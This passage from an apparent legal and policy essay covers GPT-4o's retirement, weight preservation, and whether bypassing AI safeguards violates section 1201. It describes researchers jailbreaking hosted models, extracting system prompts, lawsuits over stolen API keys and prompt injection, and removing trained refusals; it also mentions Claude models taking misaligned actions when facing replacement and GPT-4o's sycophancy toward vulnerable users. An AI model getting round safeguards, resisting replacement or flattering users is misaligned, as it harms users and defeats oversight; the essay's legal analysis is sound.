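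In early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a victims' group, had compiled 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. The collection can't establish how common the harm was or what caused it. But Altman had said in October 2025 that the model was causing some users harm "that they really didn't want." Other users credit GPT-4o with saving their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

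The safety explanation doesn't fit everything OpenAI did, because it went on selling versions of GPT-4o through the API. The oldest of these was among 17 model identifiers due to close on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). Four days later, Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported that the shutdown had gone ahead. The remaining versions are due to close on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI may have thought developers were less likely than ChatGPT users to grow attached to the model, but some attached users moved to the API.

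### What users asked for and what they tried

Together, more than half a dozen petitions drew more than 20,000 signers. Some called on OpenAI to keep running the model. *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users* asked for a "Legacy Access" setting that subscribers could use indefinitely. Others sought the model's weights. *Save GPT-4o* proposed releasing them under a non-commercial research licence, and the #keep4o community demanded text-only weights and a public apology.

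The campaign was still going in October 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 published *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a report on a new plan by a supporter called BlueBeba. BlueBeba asks for the finished model but not the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools, and compares this to keeping a dish without demanding the recipe. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI is retiring the model as outdated while still considering it valuable enough to lock up forever.

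Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users built substitutes by setting up their own versions of GPT-4o on their computers through the API. They controlled the chat program, the instructions and the stored memories, but the model still ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could shut down their versions too.

The versions sold to developers also differed from the one in ChatGPT. In *GPT4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had built an app with a permanent memory asked OpenAI to preserve the latest version, because the 2024 versions in the API were "clearly not the same." VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI had scheduled the end of API access to the ChatGPT version too. Users of a hosted model also can't be sure which model is answering them. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements*, written by campaigners,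 alleges that ChatGPT sometimes displayed GPT-4o's name while another model answered.

### Why repair law does not help

A ChatGPT subscriber had no device or copy of the model that repair law could apply to. She paid monthly for access to a service, which continued with other models. GPT-4o's security measures protected OpenAI's own computers, so no section 1201 exemption would have let her bypass them.

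The subscriber's remaining option is a contract claim, but providers of online services commonly reserve the right to change or end them, as Moxie's maker did. Altman promised plenty of notice, which might support a complaint that 15 days was too short, but he never said how much notice he meant and didn't promise permanent access. If a subscriber won, she would probably get some money back rather than the model.

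Even if she had a copy, it is unclear whether she could legally change it. Gomulkiewicz (2023) argues that cloud software is difficult or impossible to repair, and that repairing any software may infringe the copyright owner's right to make altered versions, known as derivative works. Repairs can also conflict with patents and trade secrets.

It is also not obvious what a repairer would have fixed. OpenAI and GPT-4o's admirers disagreed about whether the model was faulty, whereas Fisker and its customers agreed that brakes shouldn't cut out over bumps. The disagreement arose because the warmth that people missed was closely tied to the flattery that worried OpenAI. The company gave the newer models extra guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage emotional relationships, and many of GPT-4o's users considered those guardrails part of what was wrong with its replacement.

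### Games whose servers close

People who buy online games have a stronger claim, because they often pay once for a particular game and have many of its files. In 2024 the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game, and its buyers could no longer play it. The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft in March 2026. Ubisoft replied that players had bought limited access, not full ownership, according to a Reuters report in Aaj TV's *EU rules out mandate to keep video games playable, seeks voluntary code* (2026).

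The shutdown also led to a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Its supporters used a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it gets a million signatures, to ask for a law requiring publishers to leave games in working order when support ends. They collected 1,294,188 signatures, according to the European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026).

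The European Commission refused in June 2026, saying that it could not propose such a duty at this stage, partly because copyright gives owners exclusive rights over their games (*Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*, 2026). It also considered a duty disproportionate, according to The Express Tribune's *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal*. Instead, it will discuss a voluntary code of conduct with the industry and consumer groups.

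The Commission also pointed to existing law on digital content and services, under which players may be entitled to a partial refund if a game shuts down earlier than they could reasonably have expected. A European chatbot subscriber could try a similar argument, especially if the provider had advertised a particular model for the period she had paid for. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) notes that the British government has no plans to change its law.

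California came closer to legislating. Its Assembly voted 43 to 16 for a bill requiring publishers to give 60 days' notice of a shutdown and then provide an offline version, a patch for offline play or a full refund, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM's *曝“停止扼杀游戏”法案彻底失败！资本的大手发力施压* (2026). The bill failed in a Senate committee at the end of June. It needed a majority of the whole committee, but only four members voted for it, while three voted against and the rest abstained. The campaign is now considering a federal bill, according to Holt's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* (2026). The industry's trade association had objected that the cost could be too much for small studios. It also said publishers would have to keep renewing temporary licences for music, cars and actors' likenesses or remove them from games already sold, according to 3DM's *停止扼杀游戏”法案引争议！欧美游戏业界集体反对*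 (2026).

American players have a section 1201 exemption for abandoned games, provided the game can run without content stored on the closed server. An equivalent exemption for chatbots would be nearly useless. It would let users unlock the ChatGPT phone app, but the app sends text and displays replies and does not contain the model.

The laws that gamers want would also be much harder on an AI developer than on a game publisher. A patch for offline play often lets buyers keep using files they already have. To make GPT-4o work offline, OpenAI would have to give its whole product to people who had only rented access to it.

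### Reporting faults and retraining

Some proposals would give users rights while a model is still in service. In her 2024 TED talk, *Your right to repair AI systems*, the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of Humane Intelligence (unrelated to the maker of the AI Pin), draws on the example of farmers who fought to repair their tractors. She argues that everyone should be able to report problems with an AI system, patch it, or even retrain it for their own purposes.

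The three rights would require very different things from a developer. A right to report problems requires only a channel for complaints and someone to investigate them. It would help people who are treated badly by a system, including those who never chose to use it. A right to patch or retrain requires either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. OpenAI has offered such a service, but Digital Matters reports that customers' fine-tuned versions stopped working along with the 17 models that were shut down in October. A right to retrain a hosted model therefore lasts only as long as the developer supports that model.

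GPT-4o's history is the best reason to doubt that users should be allowed to reshape a model. According to To Vima, OpenAI had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences. This helped make the model engaging, and probably sycophantic too. People may like an answer that is bad for them, so a model adjusted to users' taste may be worse for them than the original. A defender of Chowdhury's idea could reply that quickly choosing between two answers is very different from writing a report that describes a fault. That seems right about reporting, but someone who retrains a model for her own use may still train it to flatter her.

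### How much notice is enough?

OpenAI usually gives developers far more warning than it gave ChatGPT users. Its page of API retirements lists several image models that it marked for closure on 2 June 2026 and planned to shut down on 1 December, six months later. A law could require the same notice for consumers. That would give companies time to test a replacement, and people who relied on a chatbot for emotional support time to prepare for its loss. The added expense would have been modest for GPT-4o, since OpenAI was keeping versions of the model running for developers anyway.

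A long notice period is a bad idea, though, if the model is hurting people. Keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months might have prolonged the encouragement it gave users with delusions. Legislators could allow faster withdrawal for safety reasons and require the developer to state those reasons publicly, which OpenAI did not do in January. But a company facing 13 lawsuits might leave a dangerous model running for the full period rather than publish a statement that the plaintiffs' lawyers could quote.

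A developer could reduce the danger by immediately closing the model to new users and adding warnings or stricter filters for existing ones. Even long notice only delays the loss, so most of GPT-4o's campaigners would still have wanted more.

### Preserving weights, and who keeps them

Developers rarely delete a retired model, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026). *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those the company uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include the loss to users and researchers when a model is retired, and tests in which the prospect of replacement, with no other recourse, led some Claude models towards misaligned actions (ones that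 conflict with what their developer intends). It also cites the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own.

Anthropic has not promised to let anyone use the stored models. It argues that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, though it says in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make past models available again "at some point." In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's commitments "excellent first steps" but says that finding practical ways to preserve access still needs much more work. A commenter on his post doubted the cost argument, noting that OpenAI had something like 100 models in its API.

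Anthropic has since tested continued access with one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This is very close to the "Legacy Access" that GPT-4o's users wanted. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because so many people loved it, and has not committed to doing the same for other models. It also considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model at the time of its release, so the decision was easier than for a model its own maker considered harmful.

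Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights is weak protection against abandonment because it could end if the company went bankrupt. That is when the people who relied on the models would need the weights most.

Software escrow, which Electrek recommended after Fisker's collapse, is meant for that situation. The developer would deposit the weights, the program that runs them and any separate filters with an independent agent, who would release them if the developer failed or ended support. A hospital that had built its record-keeping around one model could write this into its contract. Ordinary subscribers don't have the bargaining power to do that, so they would need a law. An escrow agreement that covered only bankruptcy would not have helped GPT-4o's users, because OpenAI retired the model by choice.

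Escrow creates a second copy of the weights that could be stolen. A developer that spends heavily on protecting a powerful model has good reason not to leave a copy with a company that protects it less well. Creditors would also object, because the weights may be the most valuable thing a failed AI company owns, and a buyer would pay less for them if customers were about to receive them too.

The escrow agent could run the model for customers on its own servers, with the filters in place, rather than give them the files, so the weights wouldn't circulate. Similarly, the European game developers' federation EGDF would like closed games to be transferred to museums and archives. Someone would still have to pay for the servers, and a similar cost ended the agreement between Fisker's owners and American Lease. Escrow therefore suits businesses that can share the cost much better than it suits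 scattered individuals.

### Releasing the weights

Publishing GPT-4o's weights would end users' dependence on any provider, and a suitable licence would also remove most of the legal obstacles that Gomulkiewicz describes. Users could keep the model unchanged or fine-tune it, and researchers could study it. Jacqui Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (2026) cites the precedent of xAI, which released the 314 billion weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 under a licence that allows nearly any use. In January 2025 Altman said, as Willison recorded, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, but that changing this was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI released some open-weight models that August, but not GPT-4o.

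Many petitioners would have found the files hard to use. At two bytes per number, a common format, Grok-1 takes up about 628 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but if it is close to that large, most people would have had to pay a hosting company to run it. They could at least have chosen the company and moved to another if that one closed.

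OpenAI also has a commercial reason to refuse, which may answer BlueBeba's complaint. When it retired GPT-4o, it said on its help page that ChatGPT's voice and image features used a similar base model. GPT-4o could therefore still reveal a good deal about products OpenAI was selling. That reason will weaken as OpenAI replaces those products, so it supports a delay better than a permanent refusal.

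The most serious objection to releasing weights is that the developer can't recall them. OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update for everyone because every conversation ran on its servers. If people had downloaded that version, some would still be using it. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards.

Supporters of release can reply that GPT-4o is old and that anyone who wants a model for harmful purposes can already download a newer one. This is a good answer to fears about weapons or hacking, but it doesn't address the harm alleged in the lawsuits, which came from the way the model talked to vulnerable people. An old model can flatter someone who has delusions as well as a new one can. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement.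 People also campaign to save good products, so the campaign alone doesn't show that the model was harmful. But it does suggest that some of those most eager to download the weights would be the users most at risk.

The petitioners' compromises would do little about this. Text-only weights would presumably leave out the ability to imitate voices or produce images, but the alleged harm came largely from written conversation. A non-commercial research licence would forbid companies from selling GPT-4o as a companion. Read literally, it would also forbid many of the petitioners from using the model as they wish, because they want to talk to it as a friend, not study it.

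Supporters' stronger reply is that adults should be free to choose what they talk to, particularly when OpenAI sold them the same model for a year and a half. Continued paid access to GPT-4o on OpenAI's servers would respect most of that freedom and still let the company intervene when a conversation became dangerous. Subscribers can't compel OpenAI to offer this access, and if the company failed, they would have nothing to run unless the weights had been placed in escrow or released earlier.

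## The 2024 petition on AI research: does bypassing a model's safeguards break section 1201?

GPT-4o's users could not access its weights, but anyone with an account can try to bypass a hosted model's safeguards with prompts. Researchers do this to learn whether a model will give biased or dangerous answers. If a safeguard counts as an access control, researchers may break copyright law whenever they bypass one. Someone who removes a filter from an abandoned model on their own computer may also break the law, and anyone who supplies the means could violate the ban on trafficking in circumvention tools.

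In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption to protect researchers who bypass AI models' safeguards. The Office rejected the petition in October 2024, largely because it doubted that the researchers were circumventing anything under section 1201. That reasoning could protect many more people than the exemption would have, but less securely, because courts don't have to follow it. The Office also considered only hosted models.

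### What the researchers asked for

Weiss wanted permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models only to study bias. His supporters wanted a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for good-faith hackers, proposed one for research into "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. Security researchers already had an exemption, but it wasn't clear that it covered this work, since a chatbot that discriminates between tenants doesn't obviously have a security flaw.

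The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) gives the proposed wording of the exemption. Researchers would have needed either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's operator. They would have had to work in a setting designed to avoid harm and would have remained liable under other laws.

The academics, from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, submitted an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said that legal risk was discouraging independent testing. The Justice Department's computer crime section, which prosecutes hackers, also supported an exemption for good-faith research into harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider widening the security exemption instead. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Office must consult, backed a new exemption and wanted to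 drop the condition about devices and permission.

The opponents were trade associations for films, music, games, news and apps, and the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. No AI developer filed an objection in its own name. The opponents argued that the exemption could cover almost any device containing AI, including a Blu-ray player, and that the technology was too new to make rules for. They also argued that the petitioners had not identified a lock, and that the researchers' real obstacle was the providers' terms of service. The Office largely accepted these last two arguments.

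### The Register's reasoning

Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, explained her decision in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She first narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that a provider offers as an online service. The supporters' evidence was about services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, and their complaints about suspended accounts could apply only to a service. They did cite research on downloadable models, but gave no example of section 1201 obstructing it. One of their sources observed that independent testers favoured Meta's models because they could run them on their own machines, where nobody could close their account.

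Perlmutter thought copyright probably protects some of the software around a model, such as the user interface and the programs that filter requests. It was unsettled whether copyright protects the model itself. She also doubted that people who use a hosted model ever access it in the sense section 1201 requires, since other programs pass messages between them and the model.

She then found that the research was probably not infringing. Even if it involved copying that the law would otherwise forbid, all four fair use factors favoured the researchers. They were studying functional software, published findings instead of a competing product, and needed to reproduce at most small portions of the software.

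The petition failed because its supporters did not show that section 1201 was hindering their research. Perlmutter concluded that the obstacle was the provider's control of its own service. Even with an exemption, a provider could suspend an account, restrict what a customer buys, or change or retire a model while someone is testing it.

She also doubted that the researchers' methods counted as circumvention. Hacking through a password check could violate section 1201, but the researchers logged in with valid credentials, sometimes on new accounts they had opened after a suspension. Most district courts have held that entering a valid password doesn't circumvent the password system, even without permission to use the password.

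Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, did not qualify as access controls, for a different reason. An access control requires people to do something to get in, whereas a researcher complies with a rate limit just by waiting before sending more requests. OpenAI's documentation shows customers how to program the delay. Perlmutter also cited a 2016 case about a coupon website that had blocked traffic from certain cloud companies. The court found that the block did not control access because the defendants could still reach the site through other companies.

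The safeguards themselves include filters, trained refusals and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider adds to each conversation without showing them to the user. Perlmutter concluded that none of them controls access to a work, because users need no key or special process to get a response, and a nearly infinite variety of requests will produce one. Even if a safeguard were an access control, she doubted that a cleverly worded request would circumvent it, since the system processes that request like any other.

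She supported this with evidence that the line between permitted and forbidden requests is blurred. In a test of 200 requests, one filtering system blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful ones but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones. This is her weakest point, because even a weak access control can qualify under section 1201. A better reason is that a refusal to discuss weapons usually has no authorised way through, whereas a password system lets in people who have the password.

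Perlmutter briefly considered fine-tuning too. She thought trained refusals were unlikely to be access controls, partly because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

### The dispute over evidence and hidden instructions

The supporters' examples showed that providers obstruct research, but they did not show that section 1201 does. One team mostly left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of a study because repeated tests led to account suspensions. Midjourney banned a researcher who was testing whether it reproduced copyrighted images, then changed its terms to threaten legal action against people who tried to violate others' rights. The researcher opened two more accounts and finished the project. Nobody identified a study that a researcher had abandoned for fear of section 1201.

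NTIA gave more weight to the academics' statements about their fear of legal consequences. In its September 2024 letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, it argued that a researcher might risk breaking a contract but not risk the much larger penalties under section 1201. But it agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits. NTIA warned that if opening a new account after a suspension were circumvention, ordinary disputes between websites and their users could become copyright violations and possibly crimes.

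The two agencies disagreed about safeguards that protect a system prompt. Copyright might cover the prompt's text, and a provider may train its model not to reveal it. NTIA reasoned that a researcher who gets the model to disclose the text has circumvented an access control. The argument for circumvention is stronger here than when a model refuses to discuss weapons, because the safeguard keeps people from reading a specific text that someone wrote. Perlmutter replied only that the conduct in the record was unlikely to qualify as circumvention.

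The Librarian of Congress adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog quotes Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, as saying the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201." Wilson's statement is firmer than Perlmutter's conclusion, which she repeatedly limited to the evidence before her.

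The researchers were denied the exemption but got much of what they wanted. They had told the Office that if their methods didn't involve access controls, they would welcome a clear statement saying so. An exemption would have protected only good-faith researchers, while Perlmutter's reasoning also protects a hobbyist or a worried parent who tests a chatbot. She noted that granting the exemption might have implied that everyone outside it was breaking the law. But a developer can still sue, and a judge can disagree with her.

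### What remains undecided about models held locally

Perlmutter made no finding about a model on a user's own disk or inside a device. Her reasons for doubting that filters and refusals are access controls don't depend on where the model runs, so a user of a downloaded model can reasonably cite them. Her discussion of accounts and rate limits doesn't apply to that user, who has neither.

Encryption is different because it controls access to the weights, which can't be read without a key. If a smart speaker's manufacturer closes and the owner wants to decrypt the weights to keep the speaker working, Perlmutter's reasoning does not protect the owner. The proposed exemption would not have helped either, since it covered research but not repair. The owner would have to rely on the exemption for consumer devices, and an opponent might object that this exemption covers computer programs, while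 weights are only numbers that a program uses.

### Three court decisions on what counts as a lock

Courts disagree about whether a section 1201 violation requires a connection to copyright infringement. The leading cases all concern companies that sold a product for bypassing someone else's lock, so they matter especially to makers of repair tools.

In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company whose universal remote worked the openers without using their changing radio code. The Federal Circuit held that section 1201 forbids only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. Homeowners had bought their openers and were entitled to use the software inside, so a remote that let them do so caused no infringement. A year later, the same court applied this reasoning when it ruled for the firm that had bypassed StorageTek's password. Under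 *Chamberlain*, a toolmaker is in a similar position to the fabric supplier in *Aro*, who was not liable because his customers had done nothing wrong.

*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) concerned a check that Lexmark's printers ran to reject other companies' toner. Static Control sold a chip that passed the check. Lexmark said the check controlled access to the software that ran the printer. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because anyone who bought a printer could read that software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

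The Ninth Circuit took a stricter view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically and was designed to evade Warden, Blizzard's software for detecting and blocking such programs. The court held that players who used the program did not infringe Blizzard's copyright, but that MDY had still violated the trafficking ban. It explicitly rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement of a link to infringement. But it found that Warden controlled access only to the live game world, which depended on Blizzard's servers, and not to the game's code, images and sounds, because players already had those files on their own computers.

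*MDY* may matter most in practice because the Ninth Circuit includes California, where many AI developers are based. The Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals, and its reading of copyright law does not bind the regional courts. Other courts have yet to choose between the two readings. In a 2026 dispute between Reddit and a company that copies search results, a New York judge left the disagreement open, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

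### Applying the decisions to AI models

Someone who breaks through the login system of a hosted model would probably lose under *MDY*, and *Lexmark* would not help him if the login is the only way in. Under *Chamberlain*, the result might depend on whether he then copied the provider's software, which would plainly link the bypass to infringement, or only chatted with the model. The link would be much weaker if he only chatted, although he could not claim, as the homeowners in that case could, that he had bought the product. A customer who logs in with her own password and then breaks the provider's rules is in a far better position, because she has not bypassed the password.

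The choice between *Chamberlain* and *MDY* matters most when the weights in a device are encrypted. An owner who decrypts the weights so that her speaker keeps working resembles the homeowner with the garage door, and under *Chamberlain* she would have a good defence. She would lose that defence if she then posted the weights online, assuming copyright covers weights, which is unsettled. Under *MDY* her purpose would not be a defence, and she would need an exemption. A technician who sold her a decryption tool would be worse off, because no exemption could protect him. *Lexmark* would help them both only if the device also held a readable copy of the weights, as Lexmark's printers held a readable copy of their software.

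If copyright doesn't cover weights, section 1201 doesn't apply to a lock that protects only the weights. But a manufacturer can easily encrypt the weights together with ordinary software, which copyright does cover.

A person who gets a hosted model to give an answer that an external filter should have blocked usually hasn't infringed anyone's copyright, so *Chamberlain* favours him. *Lexmark* does too, because he already had access to the same system through permitted requests. The developer's best case is *MDY*, because it could compare its filter to Warden, which also checked what a user was doing before allowing him to continue. The comparison is imperfect, because Warden shut cheaters out of the game, whereas a filter typically blocks one exchange and lets the user ask something else.

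Two recent New York rulings draw this line for technology other than AI models. In his *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Stein dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. He ruled that such a file doesn't control access (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention*, 2025).

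The Reddit case had the opposite outcome. Google uses SearchGuard to keep automated programs out of its search results, partly by giving visitors small tests. Reddit alleged that SerpApi's tool gets past SearchGuard by imitating human visitors, and that the AI company Perplexity used the tool to obtain Reddit's content. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that the judge found SearchGuard to be an access control and let the claims under that part of section 1201 proceed.

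This ruling is in tension with Perlmutter's reasoning. She doubted that a disguised request circumvents a filter, because the system treats it like any other request. But a program that imitates a person also succeeds because the system treats it like any other visitor. The best distinction is that SearchGuard makes visitors pass a test before it admits them, while a filter requires nothing from users who already have access. A developer could design a filter more like SearchGuard, for example by releasing certain answers only to people who prove they are doctors. A court might well call that an access control.

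If the filter and the model are both on the user's computer and the weights aren't encrypted, the developer has a weak claim under section 1201. The user can open the weights without the filter, just as the printer's owner could read its software. *MDY* also supports the user, because the Ninth Circuit held that Warden did not control access to files on the players' disks.

**Refusals in the weights** are the least likely of the four to be access controls. Someone who has downloaded a model already has all its weights, including those that produce its refusals, so training it not to refuse changes its behaviour but gives them no new access. They may still infringe if copyright protects weights and the licence forbids the change, but the developer could then bring an ordinary infringement claim without needing section 1201. The possible exception is NTIA's example of a hosted model that refuses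 to reveal its system prompt.

The trafficking ban is a poor legal barrier against distributing tools that remove trained refusals, because a model's refusal to help with a weapon is neither an access control nor a copy control. Anyone who wants such tools banned would do better to seek a new law than to hope that judges stretch a copyright statute to cover them.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen access

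Companies have nevertheless begun to use section 1201 against people who bypass AI safeguards. On 19 December 2024, two months after the Office's decision, Microsoft sued ten people in federal court in Virginia. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports that they allegedly used stolen API keys (codes that identify paying customers) and custom software to get into Microsoft's hosted OpenAI service. Microsoft says they produced thousands of images that violated its safety rules. In its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint*, Microsoft describes sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

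Microsoft's first complaint included claims under section 1201 and for computer misuse, trademark violations, racketeering, trespass and interference with its business. The proposed amended complaint again relied on section 1201, computer misuse and trademark law. It identified several developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam whom Microsoft considers part of a network it calls Storm-2139, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

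A temporary restraining order let Microsoft take over the group's web domain, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft sues hackers over alleged use of breached Azure OpenAI services*. A judge can base such a preliminary order on any one of a company's claims, so it does not establish that Microsoft's safeguards are access controls.

Microsoft's section 1201 claim may be one of the weaker ones in its suit. A stolen key is still valid, and the district court decisions that Perlmutter cited suggest that using someone else's valid credentials isn't circumvention. Microsoft could argue that the custom software defeated its content filters, but it would have to persuade a judge that Perlmutter was wrong about filters. It has a much easier case under computer misuse law, which directly forbids accessing someone else's computer without authorisation. The suit is therefore poor evidence that ordinary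 customers break section 1201 when they word a request cleverly.

### OpenEvidence's suits against its rivals

OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, tested a version of NTIA's theory in February 2025 by suing its competitor Pathway Medical. According to OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered with another medical professional's identification number and repeatedly tried to extract the chatbot's system prompt.

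OpenEvidence made five claims: theft of trade secrets, computer misuse, breach of contract, violation of section 1201 and unfair competition. For the section 1201 claim, it listed its access controls as identity checks, passwords, account blocks and the "defenses and rejections" built into its platform's code. It said these protected its source code, its other software and the chatbot's answers. If a court accepted the whole list, a chatbot's refusal would count as an access control under section 1201, as a password would.

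Pathway Medical replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that it had never obtained any part of the system prompt. It described the central event as a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept answering that the question was outside its scope. It said that Mullie, a Canadian doctor with no American identification number, had registered under his own name, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor to try Pathway's product. Pathway cited *Chamberlain* and *Lexmark* in disputing the section 1201 claim, but its account of the chat may have been a sufficient defence on its own, because if the refusals held, nobody had circumvented them.

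No judge decided the point. Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025 but kept the right to refile its claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence said it would pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that this suit also relies on section 1201.

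OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, leaving only the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Doximity has asked the judge to dismiss that case and accuses OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. A ruling on the section 1201 claim would be more informative than the Microsoft case, because the dispute is about persuading a chatbot to reveal something and, unlike the Microsoft case, doesn't involve stolen keys.

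### Contract, computer misuse and trade secrets

Even if bypassing a model's safeguards does not violate section 1201, it can still violate another law or a contract. Contracts are the most common constraint. Providers' terms of service often forbid customers to bypass safeguards, and a provider can close the account of anyone who does. OpenEvidence's terms ban even an attempt to circumvent a protective measure. An exemption would not change this, because the Copyright Office has no power to excuse a breach of contract. People who download a model may also have agreed to a licence that restricts what they do with it, and the licence does not necessarily end when the developer stops supporting the model.

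The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer misuse, covers unauthorised access to other people's computers. Courts have become reluctant to apply it to people who merely break a website's rules. NTIA pointed to *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court warned that such a reading would make millions of ordinary people criminals. It also cited *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court found that researchers would not violate the Act's criminal provisions by giving job websites false information to test them for discrimination. Using stolen keys, as Microsoft alleges, is far more serious. The Act would not normally apply to someone who changes a model on their own computer.

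Trade secret law could protect a system prompt or a set of weights that a company has kept confidential. Pathway pointed out, however, that Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and a developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can hardly claim that they are secret. Under the federal statute, taking apart a lawfully acquired product to see how it works is not an improper way to learn a secret. That would help someone who extracts the weights from a speaker she owns after its maker ends support, unless she had agreed not to, but it would not excuse her from section 1201 if she had to decrypt them.

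## Open-weight models without a maintainer: the right to modify and the loss of safeguards

Users of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models, have almost the opposite problem to users of GPT-4o. People had downloaded Llama models 1.2 billion times by early 2026, according to VentureBeat. Meta can't switch off those copies, but it can't repair them either, and a user who repairs one may damage its safeguards without noticing.

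### Has Meta abandoned Llama?

Meta has not announced an end of support for Llama, but the newest model in its list of Llama releases is Llama 4, from April 2025. A year later Meta launched a different model, Muse Spark, at first only as a hosted service. When VentureBeat asked about Llama, a spokesperson replied that the current models would stay available, which left open whether there would be new ones. Meta resumed publishing weights in October 2026, but for a version of Muse Spark and under a new licence (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

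Many Llama users could not simply switch to Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights, and running it at home takes two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion weights and runs on a good laptop.

Older versions of Llama are also becoming harder to get. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* directs people who can no longer find the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on the download page to Llama 3.3. Many customers rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and those companies drop old models too. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 3 April 2026 as the end of support for the smallest Llama 3.1 and recommends a replacement almost nine times its size. Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) scheduled several Llama 3 and 3.1 models for removal on 30 May. Cloudflare also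 planned to automatically redirect requests for another retired model, Kimi K2.5, to a newer version that costs more.

Unlike GPT-4o's users, these customers can look for another company that hosts the same weights or download a copy from someone who still has one.

### What users can repair

Suppose a housing charity runs Llama 3.1 on its own computer to summarise tenants' letters, because it doesn't want to send them to an outside company. The model's training data end in December 2023, so it has no information about later changes in tenancy law. The charity can supply the text of the new law along with each letter, without changing the weights. It can also fine-tune the model, which works well for teaching a format or specialised vocabulary but is less reliable for adding facts.

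Users can also extend a model. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, and Meta's FAQ allows developers to fine-tune it for others. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports that developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, and that one project is extending it to India's 22 official languages.

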